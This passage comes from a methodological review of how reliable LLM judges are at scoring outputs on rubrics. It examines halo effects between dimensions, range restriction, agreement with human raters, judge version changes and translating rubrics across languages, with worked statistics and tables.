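Feuer and colleagues looked for this problem in their comparisons on Arena-Hard Auto, where the judge gives a verdict on each of five dimensions and an overall verdict in a single response. They used four judges, all now old: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

They report two failures. Averaged over the four judges, most pairs of dimensions had rank correlations above 0.93, which they call factor collapse. The dimension scores also predicted the overall verdict poorly. To measure this, they fitted the regression

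o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε,

where o is the overall verdict, the f's are the five dimension scores and the β's are weights. A more flexible version adds squares and products of the scores, so that a factual error could, for instance, count for more in an unsafe answer. Even this version left much of the variance in the verdicts unexplained:

| Judge | Variance in overall verdicts left unexplained |
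|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The two findings are hard to reconcile. If one impression produced all five scores and the overall verdict, the scores should predict the verdict almost perfectly, but DeepSeek's scores predicted almost none of it.

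### Correlations between single scores and between averages

The regression used single judgements. Feuer and colleagues don't state whether they also calculated the correlations from single judgements or first averaged each system's scores over the 500 prompts. If they averaged, that could explain the whole result.

Suppose that differences between systems make up only 5% of the variance in each dimension's scores, that better systems are better on every dimension, and that the dimensions are otherwise unrelated. On single answers, any two dimensions then correlate at 0.05. Averaging over 500 prompts divides the unrelated part of the variance by 500, so the systems' averages correlate at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/500), or 0.96. A judge that scored the dimensions almost independently on each answer could therefore produce correlations above 0.93 between the systems' averages.

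The choice of systems makes this more likely. These correlations were calculated across about a dozen systems, ranging from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. A very weak system gives answers that are less correct, less complete and worse written, so any competent judge would give it lower average scores on all three.

The same doubt applies to Feuer and colleagues' finding that the dimensions explained 99.8% of the variance in the final leaderboard scores. They take this as a sign that the leaderboard's formula hides the judges' inconsistency, but averaging over prompts would also remove much of that inconsistency. And if this regression has one row per system, it has only about a dozen rows. With that few rows, five predictors would explain nearly half the variance even in random numbers. The version with squares and products has 21 coefficients, so it would fit any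 dozen rows perfectly, and its reported figure is 100%.

Their reliability figures also depend on the sample. Feuer and colleagues treat the 500 questions as items and report a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistently a set of items ranks the cases) of about 0.90 or more for correctness, completeness and style. With 500 items, alpha reaches 0.90 even if the average correlation between questions is only 0.018. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticises an analysis that fits this description for attributing to the judge a figure that partly depends on which outputs it scored. Adding very weak systems would raise alpha even if the judge stayed the same.

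Some of the correlation may also come from the rubric. Its definitions of correctness and conciseness both include the guidance that short answers typically score higher, and correctness includes following the prompt's style instructions. A judge that applied these definitions faithfully would still produce related scores.

### Changing weights or noise

A different weakness of the regression is that it fits a single set of weights to all the prompts, even though Feuer and colleagues told the judges to weigh the dimensions to suit each task.

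If a judge decides half the prompts purely on correctness and the other half purely on style, the dimension scores explain its verdicts completely within each half. But if the two scores are uncorrelated and have the same average and spread, a regression on all the prompts gives each dimension a weight of 0.5 and explains only half the variance in the verdicts. The judge then looks half incoherent even though it followed its instructions perfectly.

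If the two dimensions correlate at r, the pooled regression explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance. At r = 0.93 that is 96.5%, because the two scores are nearly identical and it hardly matters which one the judge relies on. Changes in the weights can therefore explain the low figures only if the dimensions correlated at much less than 0.93 on single answers. Either the judges distinguished the dimensions to some degree, or most of the unexplained variance has another source.

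If the weights on the rubric dimensions change from prompt to prompt, the pooled regression can explain as little as 20% of the variance in verdicts. This minimum occurs when five uncorrelated dimensions each decide a fifth of the prompts. It assumes that the dimensions have the same average and spread and aren't negatively correlated, and that the weights are unrelated to the scores, never negative and sum to one. DeepSeek without reasoning fell below 20%, so under these assumptions changing weights can't fully explain its verdicts, and some must have rested on noise or on considerations outside the rubric.

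The software also could not extract a verdict from some of DeepSeek's output, and it recorded "no preference" in those cases. This happened for about 13% of DeepSeek's dimension verdicts in the first set-up and about 17% in the second, which is too few to account for most of the gap.

GPT-4o-mini received the same instructions, and fixed weights on its dimension scores explained about 74% of the variance in its verdicts. Either the weights varied little between prompts, or the dimension scores were so similar that changing the weights made little difference to the verdicts. Fitting separate weights for each kind of prompt would show which. Feuer and colleagues define a measure that does this, using clusters of similar questions, but report no results from it.

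### Why raw correlations do not prove halo

Even correlations between single scores would not show whether a judge keeps the dimensions apart, because good work is often good in several ways. A student who argues well usually has a reasonable grasp of grammar, so a perfect rater's scores for the two would also correlate. In Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring, raw correlations between the five dimensions of the Brazilian exam rubric ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the LLM judges, compared with 0.64 for the human scores.

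Comparing LLM judges with people on the same texts is a fairer test. In an early study that helped raise concern that judges mix up rubric dimensions, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score news summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Most of its scores for different qualities correlated with one another much more strongly than the human experts' scores did. Its scores for one quality sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different quality better than their scores for the same quality.

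But random error lowers correlations, and human scores may contain more of it than LLM scores. Suppose two qualities truly correlate at 0.7. If the human scores for each have a reliability of 0.6, they will correlate at about 0.42. LLM scores with a reliability of 0.95 will correlate at about 0.67, even if the LLM confuses the qualities no more than people do.

Low correlations between dimensions don't prove that an LLM judge separates them well either. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), an LLM rated AI-written feedback for students, and most pairs of dimensions had correlations near zero, although several of the dimensions were correlated in human ratings. The LLM may have separated qualities that people merge, or it may have missed a real connection. The comparison is loose because people rated 200 pieces of feedback and the LLM rated 2,000.

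### Residual halo in essay scores

Sunkavalli tried to remove the correlation that comes from the essays' quality and measure what was left. The study used a many-facet Rasch model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the dimension's difficulty, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score and standardised the difference to get a residual.

For example, the model might predict 120 out of 200 for both grammar and argument, and a judge might give 160 for both, so both residuals are +40. If a judge's residuals for different dimensions rise and fall together across many essays, something other than the essays' estimated quality connects them. Residual halo is the average correlation between residuals over all ten pairs of the five dimensions.

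The 12 judges averaged 0.264. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 were lowest, at 0.15, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was highest, at 0.49. Measuring agreement with people would not have revealed these differences, because every judge's total scores correlated with the human totals at between 0.47 and 0.56.

Sunkavalli had planned in advance to compare the judges with trained human raters, using English essay sets 7 and 8. The human raters' residual halo was between 0 and 0.07 on set 7 but 0.26 on set 8. The pooled human figure was 0.148, and the judges exceeded it by only 0.016 more than the pre-registered margin of 0.10. The comparison also mixed different languages, essays and rubrics.

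Sunkavalli therefore ran a further check that was not pre-registered. Eleven judges scored the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and a single model for each set covered both the judges and the human raters.

| | Human raters, modelled alone | Human raters, modelled with the judges | LLM judges: median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) |
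| Set 8 | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) |

The result reversed. On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges running the check only after seeing the result of the first comparison.

The human ratings did not change between the first two columns, so the increase comes from the model. A likely reason is how it estimates an essay's quality. With only two human raters in the model, the estimate depends heavily on their own scores, so their residuals partly cancel. If the estimate used only one rater's five scores, that rater's residuals would sum to zero and correlate with one another at about −0.25 on average.

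The 0.264 could be too high or too low, because the model's estimate of an essay's quality depends mostly on the 11 judges. When a human rater thinks better of an essay than the judges do, all of that rater's residuals rise together, and the difference of opinion counts as halo. But if all the judges are too impressed by fluent prose, the model overestimates the essay, and the halo they share disappears from their residuals.

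The judges' median residual halo was almost twice as high on set 8 as on set 7. This might suggest that they separate traits less well on some essays, but Sunkavalli warns against comparing residual halo across rubrics and calibrations.

### Edits aimed at one quality

Controlled edits avoid much of this difficulty because researchers know what changed. Hu and colleagues applied 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables, with each kind designed to damage one quality. For example, deleting a sentence should make a summary less informative but no less grammatical. They found that three models, all now old, confused qualities that the edits should have affected separately. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open model trained as a judge.

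Chen and colleagues' 2026 test of overclaiming used newer judges but covered only one dimension. The judges' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits (an invariance of 0.945) but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered (a sensitivity of 0.319).

Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a graded score and chose the cut-off that turned it into a verdict. Moving the cut-off to catch more real changes (higher sensitivity) usually makes a judge react to more harmless ones too (lower invariance). To compare judges fairly, they set the cut-offs so that every judge had an invariance of at least 0.90, then compared their sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest, at 0.561, while Llama 4 Scout had only 0.093.

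The invariance figure covers changes of format, tone and word order. Chen and colleagues had also planned to test harmless edits that added length, but left them out because their three annotators disagreed too often about whether those edits kept the claim unchanged. Including them might have made the judges seem less steady. The sensitivity figure could be too low, since a judge may detect a change that is too small to alter its verdict.

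A judge that relies on a general impression would be expected to produce these results. Deleting "may" from a sentence turns a cautious claim into a firm one but hardly affects how good the sentence seems. Removing such hedges changed only 21% of verdicts, while strengthening a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", changed 44.5%. But a judge could also produce these results by attending to the right quality and missing small changes in it. Chen and colleagues asked about only one dimension, so they could not tell whether an edit also changed scores on dimensions it should not have affected.

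A fuller test would score every edit on every dimension. With five dimensions, each task would produce a table of 25 average changes. If the judge kept the dimensions apart, the large changes would appear only where the score measures the quality that the edit targets. Suppose that leaving out a filing deadline lowers only a legal answer's completeness score, while leaving out the grandmother lowers a poem's scores for completeness, style and conciseness. The judge would then be separating completeness from the other dimensions in legal answers but not in poems. Experts would first have to confirm which scores each edit should change, since one omission can make a response worse in several ways. In Chen and colleagues' study, annotators confirmed the intended effect for 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim.

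### When the numbers influence the score

Even a judge that separates the dimensions may not follow their level descriptions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, the study that reversed the numbering of rubric levels, measures how much the numbers themselves influence seven judges on five benchmarks. For each of the 35 judge-benchmark pairs, the researchers take the rate at which the judge repeats its ordinary scores and subtract the rate at which its converted scores match its ordinary ones.

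On news summaries, for example, Gemma-4-31B repeated 97.7% of its scores, but only 80.8% matched after the reversal, a shortfall of about 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4 had almost the same match rate, 81.9%, but repeated only 86.2% of its scores, so its shortfall was about 4 points. The shortfall was positive in 34 of the 35 pairings, and in 30 it exceeded 2 points, the margin the researchers regard as meaningful.

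For every judge except GPT-5.4, six of the seven, the numbering mattered most for coherence or relevance and least for consistency, which a judge can check against the original article. The researchers suggest that judges rely more on the numbers when they have nothing outside the answer to check it against. The human experts in Xiao and colleagues' study also barely distinguished coherence from relevance, so the descriptions of these two dimensions may give any rater too little guidance. On a second benchmark, though, safety was among the most affected dimensions despite having fairly explicit criteria.

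If the same pattern holds between tasks, the numbers would influence completeness scores more for a poem than for a summary whose source the judge can read. Averaging the ordinary and converted scores makes the result depend less on one numbering. It raised the rank correlation with human ratings of single outputs in 13 of 14 pairings, by at most 0.04, but it requires twice as many calls.

### One dimension per call or all together

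When a judge scores every dimension in one response, its earlier scores can influence its later ones. Asking about each dimension separately removes that influence. The Autorubric software from Rao and Callison-Burch does this by default and instructs the judge to evaluate each criterion independently.

Sunkavalli tested the approach with six inexpensive judges, scoring 125 Brazilian essays with a separate call for each of the five dimensions. Residual halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median dropped from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls can't remove halo completely, because a judge may form the same general impression of an essay in every call.

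A criterion's score can also depend on which other criteria appear beside it. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares separate and joint scoring for four open-weight judges. Chance can't explain the differences, since each judge agreed with itself at least 98% of the time on repeated runs. One of the datasets, FLASK, uses three fixed dimensions scored from 1 to 5:

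| Judge | Scores that were the same in both layouts | Answers with all three scores the same |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.1% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 24% |

The researchers then trained the judges to match their separate scores when scoring jointly, which raised agreement for Qwen3-32B from 70.1% to 83.6%. This training makes the judge more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because it uses the judge's own separate scores as the standard.

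The effect gives fixed rubrics an advantage because they present the same neighbouring dimensions in every task, so the influence at least comes from the same source. In HealthBench, another of the datasets, each medical conversation has between 2 and 32 criteria, and the verdict on one criterion may depend on how many others the judge scores in the same call.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, asked whether scoring each criterion separately brings LLM judges closer to human judgments. They ran three fast, low-priced judges on samples from seven benchmarks, once with one criterion per call and once with the whole rubric. The verdict differed between the two methods in 24% of cases for GPT-5.6 Luna, 12% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Some of these differences were ordinary inconsistency, since repeating identical whole-rubric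 requests on a subset changed 14%, 7% and 12% of verdicts, respectively.

Accuracy changed much less, with a significant difference in only four of 27 comparisons between the two layouts. Scoring the whole rubric at once improved Luna's and Gemini's accuracy by about 6 points each on essays by English learners. It reduced Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to questions, and Gemini's by 4.5 points on chatbot answers from HelpSteer2.

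The gains on the learners' essays don't show that joint scoring separates the qualities better. Both judges had been too strict with these essays and became more lenient when they saw the whole rubric. That would bring their scores closer to the human ones even if the halo effect increased.

More generally, accuracy against human labels is a poor test of whether a judge keeps dimensions separate if the labels themselves contain halo. In HelpSteer2, for example, human scores for correctness closely track those for helpfulness. Correctness is probably much of what makes an answer helpful, but if annotators also let one score influence the other, a judge that kept the two separate would match the labels less closely. These results are therefore consistent with Sunkavalli's finding that separate calls reduce halo.

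Assigning each dimension to a different judge model would go further by removing impressions peculiar to one model, but impressions that the models share would remain. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges from different companies agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of outputs scored mainly on ordered levels. Either shared training data or scoring conventions that the rubric leaves out could produce this pattern.

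Scoring dimensions separately instead of together can change scores greatly even where rankings hold. If code were scored jointly and poems separately, a gap between their scores could come from the scoring method alone, so an evaluator who wants to compare tasks should at least use the same method for all of them. The change can also differ between dimensions. When Luna scored the learners' essays with the whole rubric in view, the share of its scores that matched the human ones rose from 13% to 31% for syntax but fell from 45% to 33% for cohesion.

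## Whether LLM judges track human ratings equally well across tasks

Developers usually check an LLM judge by having people score some of the same outputs and measuring how well the two sets of scores agree. Agreement depends partly on how much the outputs differ in quality and how much random error the human and LLM scores contain. If the judge matches people closely on bug fixes but hardly at all on poems, a dimension such as completeness may mean something different in its scores for poems, but the gap could also come from these other factors.

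Even if an LLM judge agreed closely with human raters on every task, a rubric dimension could still mean different things in different tasks. The judge may have learned to score legal answers for coverage and poems for a satisfying ending, as people do. Agreement shows whether the judge can stand in for human raters within a task, but not whether those raters apply the same standard across tasks.

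### When the outputs are nearly all equally good

Researchers often measure agreement with a correlation, which falls when the outputs are more alike, even if the LLM judge and the human raters score exactly as before. Measurement specialists call this range restriction.

An LLM judge's scores can correlate less with human ratings on one task than on another even when its errors are the same size on both. Suppose a person's score and the judge's score each equal the output's true quality plus an independent error with a variance of 0.5. If true quality has a variance of V, the two scores correlate at V/(V + 0.5). The correlation is 0.67 on a task where quality has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.33 on a task where the standard deviation is 0.5.

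The percentage of identical scores can overstate how well a judge tracks human ratings. If a judge and a person each label 95% of answers safe and choose at random which 5% to label unsafe, they still agree on about 90.5% of the answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports high raw agreement without meaningful reliability where judges gave almost every answer the same label.

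Researchers can also widen the range of scores on purpose. In Contreras's study of 25 models, people rated 300 of 2,500 answers, chosen to include ones the judges had scored low, middling and high. The models' average guardedness scores from judges and people correlated at 0.78 when the judges' averages covered only those 300 answers, and at 0.63 when they covered all 2,500. The wider range explains only part of the difference, because the first comparison also used the same answers for judges and people.

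*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, by Louis Zhu, shows that a reliability figure can depend heavily on which outputs are judged. Zhu wrote short science answers that included some items from a ten-item checklist and left out others, so the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no scores, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same.

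In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied. KR-20 was also nearly the same with 10% errors on moderately varied answers (0.451) as with 20% errors on the most varied ones (0.457).

### A pass mark for judges

Zhu criticises a reliability threshold in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, by Choi and colleagues. Their method has a judge score every output under four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then fit a graded response model, which gives the probability that an output scores k or higher:

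P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the output's latent quality, βₖ is the quality at which an output has a 50% chance of scoring k or more, and α is how sharply the scores separate better outputs from worse ones. Each of the four prompt versions has its own α and βₖ values, but an output's θ is the same across versions. If the model fits similarly under every version, the judge is not sensitive to trivial wording changes.

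The model also produces a reliability figure, which is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. If the variance is 0.7 and the average uncertainty is 0.3, reliability is 0.7, the lowest level Choi and colleagues accept. They read a lower figure as a sign that an LLM "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

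Zhu objects that the figure also depends on the outputs. The model assumes that latent quality has a standard deviation of 1 in every task. If the answers in one task actually vary half as much in quality as those in another, the same judge's estimated α will be half as large for that task, and its scores will place each answer less precisely.

The results fit this objection. The judges' reliability for coherence was low on HelpSteer2, where human annotators had found nearly all the answers coherent, but between 0.84 and 0.94 on news summaries. Reliability also varied with the number of scale points. On one set of conversations, it was 0.79 to 0.86 for coherence on a three-point scale and 0.90 to 0.95 on a five-point scale. A low figure is a reason not to rank those particular answers by their scores, but it doesn't show that the judge can't assess coherence, or that "coherence" means something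 else when the judge scores chatbot answers.

Choi and colleagues also plot the quality that the model infers from a judge's scores against the scores people gave. For the coherence of news summaries, inferred quality rose steadily with the human score for every judge, though at different rates. For the visual quality of edited images, it levelled off or fell in places. They interpret the first pattern as judges and people rating the same quality on different scales, and the second as a sign that judges and people may be looking at different things. Range restriction can flatten such a curve but does not explain a fall, though chance can produce one where few outputs received a given score.

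### The same answers scored on different dimensions

One way to allow for range restriction is to check how well people agree with each other on the same outputs. In the invented example above, two people's ratings would also correlate at 0.67 on the varied task and 0.33 on the uniform one, so on both tasks the judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM and human ratings of 1,182 chatbot answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored every answer for task quality (requirements that a rater can verify), linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented content).

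| Dimension | Correlation between two people | Between a judge and a person | Between two judges | Judge–person figure as a share of the figure for two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 | 66% |

The answers, judges and people are the same in every row, so only the dimension being rated can explain the differences. On linguistic acceptability, the judges agree with one another as well as people agree among themselves, so they are judging by something consistent, but it only partly matches what people judge by.

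A standard correction for random error divides the judge–person correlation by the square root of the product of the other two correlations. The result estimates how closely the standard the judges share matches the one the people share. It is 0.83 for task quality, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.58 for linguistic acceptability.

This correction removes random error but not biases the judges share. Suppose all five judges overrate long answers to the same degree on every dimension. If the answers differ less in linguistic acceptability than in task quality, this bias accounts for more of the judges' agreement on linguistic acceptability, and the estimate falls. A narrow range of linguistic acceptability could therefore still explain some of the gap.

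The comparison is fair only because each correlation in the table is between two single raters. Researchers often correlate a judge with the average of several people's scores instead, and an average contains less random error than one person's score. If n people correlate with one another at h, using their average multiplies the judge's correlation by

√(n / (1 + (n − 1)h)).

For task quality, with three people and h = 0.474, the factor is 1.24, which raises the judges' correlation from 0.418 to 0.519. Comparing that with the 0.474 between two people would make the judges look better than human raters. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this error in a second analysis. They leave out one person, average the other two, and compare both the judges and the person left out with that average. On task quality, the judges correlate with it at about 0.49 and the person at about 0.55, so the judges are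 again at 88% of the human level.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that judges come close to people where a rubric has a verifiable answer. The pattern held in all three subject areas, with judges at 85% to 92% of the human level on task quality and 49% to 66% on the other two dimensions. But task quality was the only verifiable dimension, so anything else peculiar to it could also explain the result. A rater who knows the subject can also verify whether a chatbot invented a fact, yet the judges did little better on hallucinations than on linguistic acceptability.

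Low agreement between LLM judges and people may partly reflect disagreement among people. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judges agreed well with people on whether an answer to a riddle was right (a kappa of about 0.8) but much less on what kind of answer or error it was (0.38 to 0.52). People also agreed with one another at only 0.41 on the type of error, mostly because the guidelines left room for interpretation. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM judge's scores for human-written stories correlated with human scores at 0.31 for elaboration and 0.01 for surprise. No judge could closely match human scores for surprise if readers rarely agree about what is surprising.

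### Cases that are hard for judges but easy for people

A judge can rank outputs much as people do and still have trouble with different cases than they do. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, by Cong and colleagues, investigates this with 1,600 news summaries, eight human raters and 17 small open-weight judges. They fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the people's scores and another to the judges' scores. They treated each summary on each dimension as a case, and measured how hard it was for each group by the average distance between the group's actual scores and the scores that group's model predicted.

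The LLM judges' and human raters' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37, but their estimates of case difficulty correlated at only 0.15. Using only the larger judges and the expert raters raised the rank correlation to 0.69 for quality but left it at 0.09 for difficulty. Cong and colleagues counted a case as hard for a group if its distance was above that group's median. For consistency with the source article, 75% of cases were hard for the judges and 51% for the human raters, while for coherence, 35% were hard for the judges and 57% for the human raters.

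Cong and colleagues acknowledge that a large distance may reflect a poor fit of the model as well as disagreement. The model gives each summary a single quality estimate for all four dimensions. Suppose a summary is well written but contains one false claim. If the model predicts a 4 for consistency and all 17 judges give it a 2, the case counts as hard, although the judges agree completely and may be right. Some of the difficulty on consistency could therefore come from judges treating it as separate from general quality, which is what evaluators want them to do.

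### Physics questions, essays and plots

The studies of riddles, stories and summaries each vary the rating dimension within one task. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) instead vary the task within one subject. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark physics work that people had already marked. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 could not take images, so only the other three marked the plots.

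| Work marked | Number | Rank correlation of single judges with human marks | Agreement among human markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam answers, no solution supplied | 771 | 0.61 to 0.69 | One marker per answer |
| School and textbook answers, no solution supplied | 1,151 | 0.72 to 0.85 | All three markers gave the same mark to 77% |
| The same answers, official solution supplied | 1,151 | 0.82 to 0.89 | As above |
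| Short essays, no mark scheme | 55 scripts of five essays | −0.01 to 0.15 | Correlation of 0.05 |
| Scientific plots | 1,400 | 0.84 to 0.91 | Correlation of about 0.8 |

In an earlier version, *Criterion-Referenceability Determines LLM-As-A-Judge Validity Across Physics Assessment Formats*, Yeadon and colleagues concluded that an LLM judge's validity depends less on the model's capability than on how far the task has explicit, observable features to mark and how reliable the human marks are. In the later version, they still give checkable features as the likely explanation, but they no longer claim in the title that these features determine validity, and they add that format may not be the only cause.

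The more cautious wording is justified because the essay results are weak evidence about the judges. If two markers correlate at 0.054, the average of five markers has a reliability of only about 0.22. Even a judge that applied the markers' shared standard perfectly would then have an expected correlation of just 0.47 with that average. With 55 scripts, each correlation also has an uncertainty of about ±0.25. The judges may have misread essay quality, or there may have been hardly any common standard among the markers for them to match.

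Human marks also varied much less for the essays than for the plots, with standard deviations of 6.1 and 21.8 points out of 100. Both sets mixed student work with AI-generated work. Markers scored the two kinds of essay almost identically, but they gave the AI-generated plots an average of 40.7 out of 70, against 64.3 for the students' plots. Some of a judge's high correlation on plots could therefore come just from scoring the AI-generated plots lower than the students'.

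The role of criteria is less clear than the table suggests. The plots had no specific mark scheme, only a general scale from 0 to 5. The judges ranked the essays no better when given the content guidance that the human markers had. Yeadon and colleagues point out that a plot has visible features such as axes, labels and units, so how well judges track human marks may depend on whether quality is visible on the surface of the work rather than on whether the criteria are written down. They did not vary how checkable a single task was, which would have tested this more directly.

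Giving the judges five sample scripts with their marks changed how high the essay scores were, but not how the essays ranked. The average error of the judges' combined mark fell from 13.4 points to 3.2, which is less than the 6.8 points by which two human markers typically differed. Its rank correlation with the human marks was still only 0.03. Most human marks were close to 66, so a judge that gives every essay a mark near 64 will make small errors without telling good essays from bad ones.

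Disagreement between judges predicted their error in some tasks but not in others. On school and textbook answers, it correlated at 0.85 with the size of the error, so sending the most disputed fifth of the answers to a person would have caught 59% of the total error. The correlation was 0.40 for exam answers, 0.13 for plots and −0.28 for essays. Using disagreement to choose which essays a person should check would therefore do worse than choosing them at random.

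*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that judges' correlations with human scores differed drastically between software-engineering tasks and barely reached 0.30 for code summaries. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, keeps the dimension fixed while the task changes, as a test of a fixed rubric requires. It reports how well judges agreed with one another, not with people, on factual correctness. The results are separate for question answering and summarising because the task substantially affected that agreement.

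### The right order at the wrong level

A rank correlation ignores a judge's severity, so a judge can do well on it and still be useless for comparing tasks. In Lyu and Thompson's study of occupational tasks, workers rated AI answers on a nine-point scale, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. Suppose a paralegal gives five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge gives the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, but the paralegal would use three of the summaries without edits, while the judge's scores are all below 7.

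Lyu and Thompson took pairs of answers to the same task to which a worker had given different scores, and measured how often a judge ranked them in the same order as the worker, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.50. Of the 33 judge configurations, 25 reached at least 0.60, and the best reached 0.658. The judges differed widely in how high they scored the answers. Workers rated 61.1% of the answers 7 or higher, while the share that judges rated that high ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave nearly every answer the same score.

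Opus and a fine-tuned judge ordered the pairs equally well, but their average scores differed by 4.4 points. GPT-OSS-120B's average score was within 0.12 points of the workers' average, but it still accepted 78.4% of the answers because its scores clustered around the pass mark.

To compare tasks, a judge's average score for each task must follow the workers' average. Judges that ordered answers well within tasks were no better at this (the correlation between the two abilities was −0.06 across 32 configurations). Lyu and Thompson changed one fine-tuned judge from scoring answers one at a time to scoring about five answers to the same task together, with some scored examples in the prompt. Its correlation with workers on single answers rose from 0.214 to 0.263, but its correlation with the workers' task averages fell from 0.215 to 0.096.

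A likely reason is that a judge that sees several answers at once scores them relative to one another, so the best of a bad set gets a high mark. Differences between tasks accounted for 11.8% of the variance in its scores, down from 29.5%. Lyu and Thompson found this strong reversal in only one family of fine-tuned judges, and they changed the layout, examples and questions together. The workers' task averages are also noisy, because each answer had only one human rating. Even so, an evaluator who plans to compare tasks has reason to avoid scoring answers in batches.

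### Changing the judge and keeping the outputs

Replacing a judge often shifts the scores up or down more than it changes the ranking. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised assistants, reports this for a switch from a GPT-5.4-mini judge to GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect of switching judges can also depend on the material being judged.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared LLM judges on four datasets. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 judge with the largest raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs of answers, but left it almost unchanged on PandaLM, a broader set of pairs (78% with the small judge and 77% with the large one). The gap between the two datasets therefore shrank from 32 percentage points to 9, so whether LLM judges appear to track human ratings equally well on both depends on which judge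 is used. No judge was the most accurate on all four datasets, and moving from one release of the MiniMax judge to the next made no reliable difference on any of them.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways a new version of a judge can differ from the old one. It may shift all scores up or down, rank the outputs differently, or stop distinguishing between them. They had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, mostly because it shifted all scores up. The change in Gemma's severity was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

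When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge, it gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. The judge, rather than the proposals, caused this range restriction. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. The problem was in converting that assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in scores.

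On 48 code reviews, the same replacement made scores more lenient by 0.79 standard deviations, but the judge could still tell good work from bad. Average scores rose for both proposals and code reviews, so an evaluator who monitored only the averages would not have noticed that the judge could no longer tell good proposals from bad ones.

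## Comparing rubric scores across languages

Evaluators run the same benchmark in several languages to find out whether a system serves, for example, its Finnish users as well as its English ones. If completeness averages 4.0 in English and 3.5 in Finnish, the system may be leaving out more in Finnish. But changing the language can also change the rubric, the outputs and the norms that raters apply, and any of these can affect the score.

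The rubric's wording changes in translation because words rarely have exact equivalents. The obvious Finnish translation of "complete", *täydellinen*, also means "perfect", so a rater who reads it that way may save the top mark for flawless work. The output changes if a translator drops a qualification or smooths over a clumsy sentence. Norms are how direct, polite and detailed people expect a good answer to be. A German reply usually has to address the user as *du* (informal) or *Sie* (formal), where English has only "you". A translator who picks the wrong one can make a polite answer rude without changing any facts.

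An evaluator can isolate the effect of the wording by scoring the same answers with both versions of the rubric. The averages might look like this (invented figures):

| | English answers | Finnish translations |
|---|---|---|
| English rubric | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Finnish rubric | 3.8 | 3.5 |

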